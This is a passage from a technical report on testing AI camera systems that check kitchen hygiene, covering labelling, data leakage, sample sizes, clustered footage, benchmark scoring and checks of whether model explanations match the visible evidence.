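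One of the few direct comparisons between an AI model and food auditors, *AI-Driven Image Analysis for Enhancing Audits in Food and Beverage Industries* (Tamimi and Pratama, 2025), reports no agreement statistic of this kind. Tamimi and Pratama took 15 to 20 photographs in each of three industrial catering kitchens. ChatGPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model since overtaken by newer ones, used the photographs to score 15 criteria from 1 to 10, and three trained auditors scored the same criteria in person. In 41 of the 45 comparisons, a t-test found no significant difference between the average scores, and the abstract describes the agreement as strong.

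The test cannot support that description. A t-test shows whether the data would be surprising if the true average difference were zero, and with very few scores, hardly any difference would be. In the third kitchen, for example, ChatGPT gave pest control an average of 3.3 and the auditors gave it 4.7. If each average rests on three scores, a rough 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from ChatGPT scoring 5.5 points lower to 2.8 points higher, which rules out very little on a ten-point scale. The auditors also disagreed so much among themselves that almost any score from ChatGPT would have counted as "not significantly different".

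ChatGPT's average score was lower than the auditors' in 44 of the 45 comparisons and equal in the other one. If it had been neither harsher nor more lenient than the auditors, its average should have been lower in only about half of them. The comparisons overlap because they share auditors and photographs, but chance is still a poor explanation for the result.

Even identical averages would not have shown that the scores agreed for individual kitchens. If an auditor scores three kitchens 3, 5 and 7 and a model scores them 7, 5 and 3, the averages match, but the model reverses the auditor's ranking. To show that two methods agree on average, researchers can use an *equivalence test*. They state in advance the largest difference they would tolerate, such as half a point, and then check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that margin. A small sample makes this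 test harder to pass, but it makes a finding of "no significant difference" more likely. For the yes-or-no check items in a kitchen system, researchers should also compare the answers clip by clip.

Tamimi and Pratama acknowledge that, without agreement measures, their findings are indicative and not conclusive. They also found that the wording of the instructions significantly changed the scores for six of the 15 criteria, and not always in the expected direction. For pest control, ChatGPT gave a higher average score when told to highlight even minor deficiencies (7.0) than when told to tolerate small imperfections (5.0).

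In the study, ChatGPT judged photographs while the auditors judged whole kitchens, so a gap in their scores could mean that the model misread an image or that the image left out something the auditors saw. To test the model alone, the evaluator should show labellers exactly the footage that the system receives. Finding out what the cameras miss requires a separate comparison with the judgments of someone in the kitchen.

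### A labelling procedure for test clips

Setting the correct answers starts with written criteria, because the rules are often vague. Ho points out, for example, that health codes require "adequate spacing" between foods. Elias's training material shows how to make such judgments more uniform, using a rule that lets kitchens hold food without temperature control for up to four hours. Inspectors had to identify the key point of each part of the rule and how much discretion, if any, they had. They then applied their answers to five scenarios. Wraps still on sale after their four hours were out of compliance, with no discretion. Cooked meats with correct time marks but no written procedures could pass the first time an inspector found them, with a note requiring the procedures by the next visit.

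A hygiene manager could prepare a similar set of borderline images for the hair item. These are invented examples:

| Image | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hairnet has ridden up and shows a thin strip of hair at the forehead | Compliant | The net still holds the hair in place |
| Loose ponytail hangs below a cap | Breach | The hair could touch food |
| Cook takes off a cap for two seconds beside an open salad | Breach | The chain's rule sets no minimum time |
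| Steam hides the cook's head throughout the clip | Unclear | Nobody can tell whether the hair is covered |

Two trained people then label every clip without seeing each other's labels, the system's output or the kitchen's inspection record. The Florida results suggest choosing people who don't know the kitchens. The manager should start with a pilot batch of perhaps 100 clips and calculate kappa for each check item. If kappa is low, the manager should rewrite the criterion and have the pair label a new batch before anyone tests a model. A rare breach may need a larger batch, since 100 clips might contain only one or two examples.

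A third, more senior person decides the cases where the pair disagree and writes down why. This *adjudicator* should also check a random sample of the clips where they agreed, because two people can make the same mistake. Difficult cases can be added to the borderline set, much as King County's inspectors discussed photographs from the field. If a decision changes the criterion, someone must relabel the earlier clips it affects. The evaluator should also keep the original labels, which show how well one trained person matches the final answers, so that the system's score can be compared with a human's.

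Labellers need the "unclear" option because otherwise a guess about a bad view would be recorded as the correct answer. They should record whether the problem is the image or the rule, since a better camera position may fix the image, but only the manager can clarify the rule. Evaluators may leave unclear clips out of the main scores, but they should report how many there were and how much they could change those scores. Suppose a test has 50 clear breaches, of which the system flags 45, and 30 unclear clips. Its sensitivity is 90% on the clear cases. If all 30 unclear clips were breaches, its overall sensitivity would be between 56%, if it flagged none of them, and 94%, if it flagged them all.

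### When a model drafts the labels

Double labelling is slow, so developers may have a vision-language model draft the labels and ask people to correct them. Xu and colleagues, for example, partly automated the labelling of FoodMonitor. These drafts are useful for finding clips worth labelling or preparing training data, but they are risky in a test, especially when the model under test is of the same kind as the one that produced them.

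The model that drafts the reference labels and the model being tested may miss the same breaches. Suppose the footage contains 50 real breaches and the drafting model misses ten because shelves partly hide the cooks. If reviewers check only the breaches in the draft, the reference labels will contain 40. A similar model that finds the same 40 will then score 100% for sensitivity, although its true sensitivity is 80%. A better model that finds all 50 will also score 100%, but the evaluator will count its ten extra detections as false alerts.

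Asking reviewers to watch every clip helps only if they judge each one for themselves. A tired reviewer who sees "no breach" already filled in may well accept it. For the final test, two people should therefore label the clips without seeing any draft labels. If the budget doesn't allow this for the whole set, they should at least label a random sample this way, including clips in which the drafting model found nothing. The evaluator can then estimate how many breaches the drafts missed and whether the model under test missed the same ones.

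## How many test cases are needed, and how to split them

Once the correct answers are settled, the evaluator must decide how many clips to test and which ones, based on the claim the test must support. Showing that a system finds most uncovered hair takes far fewer clips than showing that it misses less than one breach in a thousand. The test gives little support to either claim if the system has already learned from the test footage.

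### How test footage leaks into training

*Data leakage* occurs when information from the test cases is used to build the model. The model then scores well partly because it was developed on those cases or very similar ones.

Leakage is especially easy with video. Suppose a developer takes one frame a second from a one-minute clip of a bareheaded cook, pools the frames with those from other clips, and randomly assigns 80% to training and 20% to the test. About 12 of the cook's 60 frames go to the test. Almost all of them have a near-copy in the training set from a second earlier or later, so the model can classify them correctly by matching the cook's shirt.

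*Critical analysis on the reproducibility of visual quality assessment using deep features* (2020) re-examined a method for rating video quality in which frames from the same video had ended up in both the training set and the validation set, which developers use to check progress. When all frames from each video were kept in the same set, the model sorted 46.5% of test videos correctly into five classes, compared with 41.1% for always guessing the most common class.

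Keeping each clip whole is not enough for a kitchen system, because clips from one shift share the same cooks, uniforms and lighting, and clips from one kitchen share a background. If the staff in a kitchen with blue tiles rarely wear hairnets, a model may learn to raise an alert whenever blue tiles appear. It would do well on other clips from that kitchen and badly elsewhere. An engineer interviewed for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) described the similar mistake of pooling the images from every vehicle and splitting them at random.

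How to split the footage depends on where the developer claims the system will work. If it will only run in kitchens that supplied its training footage, the developer can train on footage from March and test on footage from May. If it will run in other kitchens, the test footage must come from kitchens that were not used in training. For example, the canteen chain could assign 15 of its 40 canteens to training, five to choosing settings and 20 to the final test.

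### Avocados, tea and the order of the steps

Developers should make this split before they extract frames or alter any images. Xu and Lu describe two food studies that made the split afterward.

Davur, Kämper and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Ripeness of Hass Avocado Fruit Using Deep Learning*, photographed 80 avocados every day until they were ripe, which produced 551 images. They cut the images into 44,096 small squares and randomly assigned about two thirds of each image's squares to training and a fifth to the test. Each square had the same label as its whole image, the number of days until that avocado was ripe. The model was therefore tested on squares from the same images it had trained on, with the same labels. The average error was 1.17 days, but Xu and Lu say this should not be read as the error on fruit that was not in the training data. They call for a new test that holds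 out whole fruit and whole storage batches.

The tea study used *augmentation*, which means adding altered copies of images, such as rotated or brightened ones, to make the training data more varied. The researchers expanded 836 photographs into 9,196 images, with eleven versions of each photograph, and only then chose the test images at random. Xu and Lu call this a risk of leakage, which probably understates the problem. If a fifth of the images went to the test set, the chance that a given test image had no other version of the same photograph in the training set was about one in ten million. The researchers also tested the system on separate scenes with different lighting, and those results should be judged on their own.

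In a kitchen project, the developer should first assign kitchens to training or testing, then cut the video into clips and frames, and augment only the training images. Deleting near-identical images is useful but does not replace splitting by kitchen. *Deep Learning-Based Meat Freshness Detection with Segmentation and OOD-Aware Classification* (2026) reports removing 4,907 of 11,163 images as near-duplicates before splitting the rest. Photographs of the same cut of meat from different angles could still have ended up in different sets, and the study leaves splitting by group to future work.

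The developer also needs a record linking every frame and altered copy to its clip, shift and kitchen, because nobody can check for leakage without one. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) examined 128 standard datasets of measurements over time and found that 41 had test sets that were not independent of the training data, and that 65 lacked the information needed to check whether the sources were separate.

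Leakage can happen without any training. An operator may give a vision-language model the hygiene rules, look at its mistakes on the test clips, reword the rules and test again. After a few rounds, the wording fits those clips. Xu and Lu say that a test set stops being independent once its results repeatedly guide design choices, so the operator should reword the rules using other footage and run the final test once. Public test images can also leak. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found images shared between the training and test portions of every dataset it analysed, and a large model may have trained on public test images before the buyer tests it.

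### What a test with no misses can prove

Even if a system flags all 100 breaches in a test, its true miss rate could still be well above zero. A system that misses 1% of breaches would flag all 100 about 37% of the time.

To find the highest miss rate that remains plausible, let *p* be the chance that the system misses any one breach. The chance that it flags one is 1 − *p*, so the chance that it flags all *n* is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The evaluator looks for the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

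(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A clean result would be even less likely at any higher miss rate, so this value is the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. For 100 breaches the limit is 2.95%, which is close to the rule of three's estimate of 3 divided by the number of breaches. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same limit for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular bad reaction.

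| Miss rate to rule out | Independent breaches needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 |
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |

Small tests often miss rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to tests that try to provoke harmful answers from AI models. If a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand, a test of 313 prompts will produce no harmful answers 73% of the time.

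A test of the minimum size also often fails good systems. A system with a true sensitivity of 98% has only a 30% chance of flagging all 59 breaches in the second row. With more breaches, the evaluator can allow some misses. One miss in 93, or two in 124, also rules out a miss rate of 5% or more, and the same system would pass the 124-breach test about 55% of the time. The evaluator has to fix the number of breaches and the allowed misses in advance, because someone who keeps adding clips until the result looks good enough will eventually pass some bad systems.

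If the buyer wants 95% confidence in several check items at once, each item needs a stricter test. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which covers software that reads amounts and account details, suggests dividing the permitted 5% chance of error among the requirements. With four check items, each gets 1.25%, and the number of breaches needed rises from 59 to 86 per item.

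The same work warns against treating 2,995 as a universal sample size, and Xu and Lu say that such figures are not food-safety prescriptions. The calculation assumes that the breaches are independent and representative of those the system will meet. Detecting every breach in 2,995 clips of bareheaded cooks in bright light would be little evidence that the system works in dim kitchens.

### Why 960 clips may count as 200

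Clips of breaches are rarely independent. A cook who works bareheaded for ten minutes fills ten one-minute clips, but the evaluator should count one breach. Even separate breaches in one kitchen are related. If the camera hangs too high to show a hairline, the system may miss every breach there.

Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation, written ρ. At 0, results from the same kitchen are no more alike than results from different kitchens. At 1, all the results from one kitchen are identical and, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains for groups of related test questions, each group counts as a single observation. With *m* clips per kitchen, the *design effect* is the number by which to divide the total:

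design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose a test has 960 breach clips, 20 from each of 48 kitchens, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 960 clips carry about as much information as 200 independent ones. If the system missed none, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 1.5%, not the 0.3% that the raw count suggests. The result depends heavily on ρ:

| Correlation ρ | 960 clips count as | Upper limit on the miss rate if none missed |
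|---|---|---|
| 0 | 960 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 331 | 0.9% |
| 0.2 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 91 | 3.2% |
| 1 | 48 | 6.1% |

Collecting more clips from the same kitchens helps very little. With ρ at 0.2, doubling the number to 40 per kitchen raises the equivalent number of independent clips from 200 to only 218, and no number of clips from 48 kitchens could raise it above 240. Taking the original 960 clips from 480 kitchens, two from each, would give the equivalent of 800 independent clips. An evaluator with a fixed labelling budget should therefore spend it on clips from more kitchens.

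Putting the reduced number into the zero-miss formula is only an approximation, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calls a first-order heuristic. The design-effect formula describes how clustering affects the uncertainty of an average, and it assumes similar numbers of clips per kitchen. It does not give an exact limit for a test with no misses.

A more practical difficulty is that the evaluator has to supply ρ, and a test with no misses cannot show whether misses cluster. Xu and Lu add that resampling the results does not help, since every resample also contains no misses. The evaluator could estimate ρ from an earlier test in which the system did miss some breaches, or report the limit for several values of ρ, as in the table. Borrowing a complete design effect from another study is riskier. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care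 Patients* notes that design effects do not carry over easily between settings, because they depend on the number of cases per group.

Even a tiny correlation matters when each kitchen supplies a lot of footage. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* gives the example of 1,000 observations per group with a correlation of 0.01, which makes the design effect about 11. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) used simulations to compare ways of calculating intervals for grouped test questions. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave reliable intervals at every sample size, including small ones. An evaluator with ten kitchens should probably ask a statistician to fit such a model.

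A cautious evaluator can avoid guessing ρ by counting kitchens instead of breaches. If the system caught all 20 breaches in each of 48 randomly chosen kitchens, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that it would miss one or more of 20 breaches in at most 6.1% of similar kitchens. This is a weaker claim than one about individual breaches.

广西电子商务企业联合会's *Specification for Performance Testing of Artificial Intelligence Image Recognition Algorithms* (2026), a working draft from an e-commerce association in southern China, calculates a minimum of 9,604 test images, which it rounds to 10,000. That many images would be enough to estimate overall accuracy to within one percentage point if the images were independent, but the draft doesn't correct for related images. It also asks for at least 1,000 images per class in classification tests, which a camera recording one frame a second could supply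 in 17 minutes by filming a single bareheaded cook. The draft takes 60% of its test images from public collections such as ImageNet and COCO, which contain mostly everyday objects and scenes, so a kitchen system could pass largely on images unrelated to hygiene.

### Separate test sets for rare breaches and false alarms

Serious breaches may be too rare to collect by waiting for them to happen. Only three of the 3,307 violations in FoodMonitor involve hand hygiene. If a breach appears in one clip out of 1,000, an evaluator would need to label about 299,000 clips of ordinary footage to find the 299 breaches that can rule out a 1% miss rate.

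The solution is an *enriched set*, to which the evaluator deliberately adds breaches. Some can come from complaints, pest-control records and footage that managers saved after an incident. Staff can act out others, such as handling raw chicken and then salad, using food that nobody will eat. The evaluator should vary the conditions that make a breach hard to detect, including distance, lighting and how much of the cook is visible, and report sensitivity separately for each. A single figure for pests, for example, would hide any difference in sensitivity between a rat in the middle of the floor and a cockroach under a shelf.

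People who act out a breach for the camera may make it too obvious. Xu and Lu raise the same concern about food defects prepared in a laboratory and want natural ones tested as well. The evaluator also should not use the system being tested to search for breaches, because the search would leave out the ones the system misses.

A test set enriched with violations cannot show how many false alarms a kitchen will get. Violations are more common in the set than in the kitchen, which inflates precision. The compliant clips may also be unusual, especially if someone chose them for being clearly compliant. *PaSBench-Video* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI models can warn of accidents in video, therefore tests warnings on 481 videos that contain a risk and measures false alarms on another 259 that don't.

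A kitchen evaluator should also measure false alarms on a *representative set* of ordinary footage, drawn at random from different kitchens, days and times. It should include the lunch rush, deliveries and the evening clean, when steam, boxes and mops may cause errors. Small differences in specificity matter because a camera that runs ten hours a day produces 600 one-minute clips. If nearly all of them are compliant, a specificity of 99% means about six false alerts a day, while 99.9% means about four a week in a kitchen that opens every day.

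### Two percentages from one packaging test

Even with good test sets, a report can mislead by dividing by the wrong total. Banús, Boada and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for the quality control of thermoforming food packages*, tested a camera system that rejects badly sealed packages. In a 105-minute production run with machine problems, it produced these results:

| | Defective seal | Sound seal | Total |
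|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 206 | 13 | 219 |
| Accepted | 3 | 4,082 | 4,085 |
| Total | 209 | 4,095 | 4,304 |

The system missed three defective packages. Banús and colleagues report a false negative rate of 0.07%, which is those three misses divided by all 4,304 packages. Only 209 of the packages were defective, and the system caught 206 of them, so its sensitivity was 98.6%.

Banús and colleagues mistakenly claimed that the system would detect at least 99.93% of sealing defects. Missed defects made up 0.07% of all packages, so 99.93% is the share of all packages that were not missed defects, and most of those packages had nothing wrong with them. Xu and Lu recalculated the sensitivity from the published counts.

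Dividing misses by all the items inspected makes any system look better than it is when defects are rare. In a second run without machine problems, 38 of 6,576 packages were defective. A system that accepted every package would have missed all 38, but its miss rate calculated this way would have been only 0.6%. The real system caught all 38, but by the zero-miss formula, its true miss rate among defective packages could still have been as high as 7.6%.

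For the run with problems, the two-sided 95% interval for sensitivity is 95.9% to 99.7% if the defects were independent. They probably were not, because one badly adjusted machine can spoil many packages in the same way, so the true uncertainty is likely greater.

### A reporting table for each check item

The evaluator should report each check item separately. The table below gives invented results for the canteen chain's four check items, from the 20 canteens kept out of training. The sensitivity figures come from an enriched set and the specificity figures from ordinary footage. The intervals assume that, within a canteen, the correlation is 0.2 between breaches and 0.01 between compliant cases.

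| Check item | Breaches (sites) | Equivalent independent breaches | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Compliant cases (sites) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair restraint worn | 120 (20) | 60 | 95% (86–99%) | 4,000 (20) | 98% (97–99%) |
| Handwashing sink not blocked | 80 (20) | 50 | 100% (at least 94%) | 4,000 (20) | 99% (98–99%) |
| Goes to sink after raw meat | 6 (5) | 6 | 83% (36–100%) | 400 (20) | 90% (86–93%) |
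| No visible residue at closing | 120 (20) | 60 | 80% (68–89%) | 600 (20) | 95% (93–97%) |

A note under the table should define a case for each item. For hair, a case is a one-minute clip. For the raw-meat rule, it is one occasion when a cook finishes handling meat, and for residue, it is one closing time. The note should also give the model version and settings, and the number of cases on which the system abstained.

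If the chain had required a sensitivity of at least 90%, the hair item would not yet pass, because its interval extends down to 86%. The system may well be good enough, and testing it on breaches from more canteens could confirm that. The sink item would pass. The chain has almost no evidence on the raw-meat item, because six breaches are too few to distinguish a system that misses most breaches from one that misses almost none. The residue item would fail, because even the top of its interval is below 90%, and testing more clips from the same system is unlikely to change that.

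## Checking that each finding rests on visible evidence

In its test, the canteen chain counts an alert about uncovered hair as correct if the clip shows a bareheaded cook. Suppose two cooks are at the bench, one bareheaded and one in a hairnet, and the system draws its box around the cook in the hairnet. The chain would count the alert as correct, but the shift manager would speak to the wrong person.

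An evaluator should therefore score the verdict, the location and the explanation separately. In this example, the verdict is right and the location is wrong. If the box is around the bareheaded cook but the text describes a slipped hairnet, only the explanation is wrong. A manager who trusts that explanation may show the cook how to fit a net when the real problem is that the kitchen has run out of them.

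### What a justified alert contains

A justified alert gives someone who was not in the kitchen enough to check it against the clip. This is an invented one under the chain's hair rule:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Rule | Check item 1: everyone preparing exposed food at the bench wears a hair restraint |
| Observed fact | A person is chopping lettuce. Hair is visible from the forehead to the neck, with no hat or net. |
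| Place | Canteen 12, bench camera, left end of the bench, with a box around the person's head in each cited frame |
| Time | 14 May, 11:42:10 to 11:42:50 |
| Person | The person in the blue apron, tracked as number 2 in this clip |
| Not visible | The person's chin, so the alert covers head hair only |

An alert about a dirty bench would have no entry for a person. The tracking number lets a reviewer find the right cook in the clip without the system identifying anyone by name.

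The "observed fact" entry contains no judgement about the rule. In *TSHA*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) separated observation from judgement when they labelled images for a test of whether models can find hazards in homes. A model first described the objects in a room without judging safety, then proposed hazards, and then rejected any hazard whose object was not visible. In a kitchen, this separation helps when people disagree about a rule. If the alert records "a strip of hair at the forehead, below the edge of a net", the hygiene manager can apply the chain's own criterion for nets that have ridden up. If it records only "hair violation", the manager has to review the footage again.

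Without the last entry, an auditor might take this alert as evidence that the cook's beard was covered.

### How FoodMonitor scores an alert

FoodMonitor, which Xu and colleagues published in May 2026, tests several of these parts on real kitchen footage. It has 477 one-minute clips from public caterers, school cafeterias and factory canteens. The clips show 1,031 tracked people, and 78.4% of them contain more than one person. Of the 3,307 labelled violations under the 27 check items, 2,533 concern a particular worker and 774 concern the kitchen itself.

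Models and people produced the labels in several steps. Tracking software followed each worker, and annotators corrected the tracks. One model described what each worker did, a second compared the descriptions with the rules to list possible breaches, and a third checked that list against the frames. Experts then reviewed the results. A worker's breach could therefore have reached the experts without a label if the descriptions contained no sign of it.

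An alert about a worker has to pass two stages. The first checks its boxes by *intersection over union*, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. The scoring software compares each of the alert's ten or more timed boxes with the tracked position of every worker at that moment, and assigns the alert to the worker with the highest average intersection over union. The alert passes this stage if that average is at least 0.3 and at least 60% of its boxes fall within half a second of a tracked position.

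The second stage checks the violation. The alert must name the right rule category, and its description must mean the same as a labelled violation, as judged by a language model. Each labelled violation can match only one alert. Alerts about the kitchen itself go straight to this stage, so the model being tested does not have to show which bench is dirty.

Xu and colleagues calculate F1 separately for workers and for the kitchen, then average the two to get an overall score. The table gives the results for all 11 models.

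| Model | Worker alerts that pass on location | Of those, share with the right violation | Precision, workers | Sensitivity, workers | F1, kitchen | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.729 | 0.459 | 0.335 | 0.214 | 0.459 | 0.360 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.580 | 0.573 | 0.332 | 0.208 | 0.376 | 0.316 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 0.695 | 0.393 | 0.273 | 0.129 | 0.421 | 0.298 |
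| GLM-4.6V | 0.385 | 0.614 | 0.236 | 0.141 | 0.382 | 0.279 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.416 | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.171 | 0.297 | 0.250 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.370 | 0.535 | 0.198 | 0.108 | 0.321 | 0.231 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.378 | 0.515 | 0.195 | 0.141 | 0.254 | 0.208 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.211 | 0.512 | 0.108 | 0.069 | 0.303 | 0.193 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.158 | 0.329 | 0.052 | 0.019 | 0.242 | 0.135 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 0.210 | 0.646 | 0.135 | 0.060 | 0.180 | 0.132 |
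| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.109 | 0.665 | 0.072 | 0.045 | 0.204 | 0.130 |

The best model, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, scored only 0.360. Its precision for workers is the product of the first two columns:

precision = share that pass on location × share of those with the right violation = 0.729 × 0.459 ≈ 0.335

Out of every 1,000 alerts about workers, 271 failed because their boxes did not fit any worker, and another 394 fitted a worker but did not describe a labelled violation. The remaining 335 counted as correct. Google's Gemini-3-Flash reached almost the same precision with different errors. Fewer of its boxes fitted a worker, but a larger share of those that did had the right violation. A buyer should ask for both rates because the remedies differ. A separate person detector could supply better boxes to a model that identifies violations well, but it would not help a model that boxes the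 right cook and misclassifies the mask.

Sensitivity was lower still. The best model found about one in five of the workers' violations and missed the rest.

These scores are for the models that Xu and colleagues tested. Nobody appears to have published FoodMonitor results for newer models by early December 2026. Models have improved quickly since that study, so a buyer should not assume 0.360 is still the best available score. A vendor with a newer model could run the test and report its score.

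### Why even these scores may be generous

An intersection-over-union threshold of 0.3 is loose, because two boxes of equal size reach it when they share only 46% of their area. If two cooks stand side by side in touching boxes of the same size, a third box of that size that covers half of each cook's box has an intersection over union of one third with each. It passes, although nobody could tell from it which cook the alert is about. A threshold of 0.5 would reject it.

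The second stage has a more serious weakness. As Xu and colleagues describe it, the software compares the alert's description with the violations of all the workers, not only those of the worker inside the boxes. Suppose one cook wears a mask properly and another wears one below the nose. A model that boxes the first cook and writes "mask below the nose" passes the first stage because the boxes fit a worker. It also passes the second because the other cook's mask was below the nose, so the alert counts as correct even though it attributes the violation to the wrong person.

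The 0.729 is therefore the share of alerts whose boxes fit *some* worker. The share that identified both the right worker and the right violation could be well below 0.335, particularly as most clips show several people who may be breaking the same rule. Xu and colleagues could measure the effect with their existing labels by accepting a match only with the boxed worker's own violations. Anyone using their protocol in a kitchen should make that change, at least for alerts that might lead to action against a named person.

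The mix of violations also limits what the scores mean. Dress code accounts for 2,381 violations, mostly involving masks, which is 72% of the whole set and 94% of the violations by workers. A model that found every dress-code breach and nothing else would therefore have a sensitivity of 94% for workers. Food handling has 145 violations, personal habits such as smoking have four, and hand hygiene has three. The canteen chain has no rule on masks, so it could learn little from a good FoodMonitor score about how well a model checks its hair rule, and almost nothing about how well it checks its handwashing rule.

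### Splitting a rule into conditions that a person can check

A FoodMonitor alert states a model's conclusion in a sentence but doesn't show how the model applied the rule. In September 2026, *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* introduced GUARDEN, a method that breaks a rule into small conditions, tests each one against the image, and combines the results using ordinary logic to reach a verdict.

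The first step happens once per rule, before any image arrives. One language model proposes a way to split the rule, and another scores the split and suggests corrections. They repeat this until the score stops improving or each part is *atomic*, which means that it concerns either one object in a given state or two objects in a given relation. For a simplified version of the Food Code's hair rule, the result might be:

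breach = (person near exposed food) AND NOT (hat or net covering the hair) AND NOT (person serving only drinks and wrapped food)

When an image arrives, a vision-language model lists the objects that these conditions require, such as a person, a hairnet and chopped vegetables. A detector looks for each object and draws a box around it, another model estimates how far each one is from the camera, and a text-recognition tool reads any writing. If the detector's confidence is below 0.8, the vision-language model suggests a different word for the object and the detector tries again. Fixed rules about overlap and depth then determine how the objects relate. For example, a net counts as covering the hair if its box overlaps the head enough and lies in front of it.

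Finally, the software puts the answers into the formula. For a bareheaded cook at the bench, the first condition is true and the other two are false, so the result is a breach. A reviewer who disagrees can see which condition was wrong.

Writing a rule this way also reveals conditions that cannot be checked from a single image, such as whether someone serves only drinks and wrapped food. Some written rules are also too vague to split properly. Advertising rules had the most compilation errors, and 86% of those the researchers examined were conditions with undefined words such as "large" or "many". A hygiene manager would have the same problem with "adequate spacing", but could find and fix it before the system went live.

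Because the formula contains NOT, if the detector misses a hairnet, the software treats the hair as uncovered and sends a false alert. This could happen often. In the food images, the detector's first attempt fell below the confidence threshold for about one in five plainly visible objects, even after the system had built up a list of better search words. GUARDEN's conditions can only be true or false. A kitchen version would need a third value, "could not be seen", and would abstain whenever that value left the verdict in doubt.

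### What GUARDEN's food-safety score shows

On food safety, GUARDEN reached an F1 of 84.4 out of 100. Direct prompting, in which the same model (Google's Gemma 4 26B) received the image and the rule text and gave a verdict, scored 45.4. The best of the other methods scored 82.6. GUARDEN's lead of 1.8 points over that method is too small to mean much, because its own score had a standard deviation of 3.5 points over three runs.

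Direct prompting is also a weak comparison because larger models do much better at it. Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 77.4 this way, although GPT-5.4 scored only 60.9. A buyer could therefore have gained most of the improvement by choosing another model. The better evidence for checking conditions against located objects comes from an experiment that removed this step. When Gemma judged the same list of conditions from the raw image, the score fell from 84.4 to 75.9.

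All of these scores come from artificial images. The researchers took 3,063 written cases from Chicago's public food inspection records and used two Google image generators to make ten pictures of each. They made difficult compliant images by editing the pictures of violations, for instance by deleting a forbidden object or adding a missing one. They checked the images by hand and discarded those in which the violation was unclear.

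An image generator given a written description of a breach tends to show it in plain view, whereas a ceiling camera may show it small, blurred and half hidden by a shelf. The subject matter also differs from FoodMonitor's. The design, upkeep and cleaning of the premises account for 47% of the food images, and hygienic practices for less than 5%. The results support splitting rules into conditions, but they do not predict how well GUARDEN would work on kitchen footage.

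The method is also slow, averaging about 12 seconds per food image. It would probably suit a second check on clips that a faster detector has already flagged.

### Explanations that describe things that are not there

A model can reach the right verdict and still invent part of its explanation. Wang, Zhao and colleagues studied this in *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (November 2026), using models that judge whether internet memes are harmful. They broke each explanation into individual visual claims and checked each claim against the image. On one collection of memes, a model with 7 billion parameters classified 66.4% of the memes correctly, and the images supported 73.3% of the claims in its explanations. A method that let the model crop and inspect the image raised accuracy to 78.9%, but the share of supported claims fell slightly, to 71.4%. For a larger model from the same family,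 the share was 69.1%.

The models made errors more often about the attributes and relations of objects than about whether the objects were present. They also sometimes gave the wrong reason when they had every visual fact right, for example by correctly calling a meme harmful but naming the wrong target.

Memes rely on jokes, captions and political references, so these percentages do not apply to kitchens. The pattern of errors is still a concern, because many hygiene rules depend on attributes and relations. For example, a model usually has to establish whether a hairnet covers the cook's hair rather than whether a cook and a hairnet are present.

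Wang and colleagues also trained a model by rewarding it for claims that the image supported, which raised the share of supported facts from 73.3% to 94.5%. Part of this gain may come from making fewer claims, because the explanations became more concise and the training reward used the same kind of score as the test.

Li and Liu (2026), in *EviSafe*, found a similar gap when they tested 11 models on requests that combined text with an image, in areas such as fraud, self-harm and physical hazards. In 29.8% of the records, the model made the right decision but did not correctly identify the evidence behind it. It got both right in only 9.8% of the records.

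The canteen chain can check its own system in the same way. Suppose an alert reads "A cook in a blue apron is holding lettuce with a bare hand". A reviewer would check four facts: there is a cook, the apron is blue, the cook is holding lettuce, and the hand is bare. If the hand is gloved, the other three facts are correct but the alert is worthless. The reviewer should therefore record both the share of facts that are correct and whether the decisive one, here the bare hand, is correct.

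### Testing whether an alert depends on its evidence

An explanation can also be entirely true and have nothing to do with how the model reached its verdict. A model that raises an alert because of a kitchen's blue tiles may still describe the cook's hair accurately. The evaluator can find this out by changing the footage and running the system again. For a correct alert about uncovered hair, these are the results to look for:

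| Change to the clip | What should happen to the alert |
|---|---|
| Hide the cook's head in every frame | The system records "not judged" |
| Hide an equal area elsewhere in the same frames | The alert stays |
| Put a hairnet on the cook | The alert disappears |
| Change the colour of the cook's apron | The alert stays |
| Swap in a clip of a compliant cook from the same camera | The alert disappears |
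| Replace every frame with a black one | The system records "not judged" |

The tests matter most for vision-language models. In a simple detector system, fixed code generates the alert from the bounding boxes, so a reviewer can see which boxes produced it, although the detector may still be relying on the background.

### Hiding the cited region

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, ran this test on small video models that give a box and a time for each step of their reasoning. They blacked out the boxes that a model had cited and counted how many of its correct answers became wrong. They then did the same with boxes of equal size at random positions in the same frames. The difference shows how much the answer depends on the cited region:

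gap = share of correct answers lost when the cited region is hidden − share lost when an equal area elsewhere is hidden

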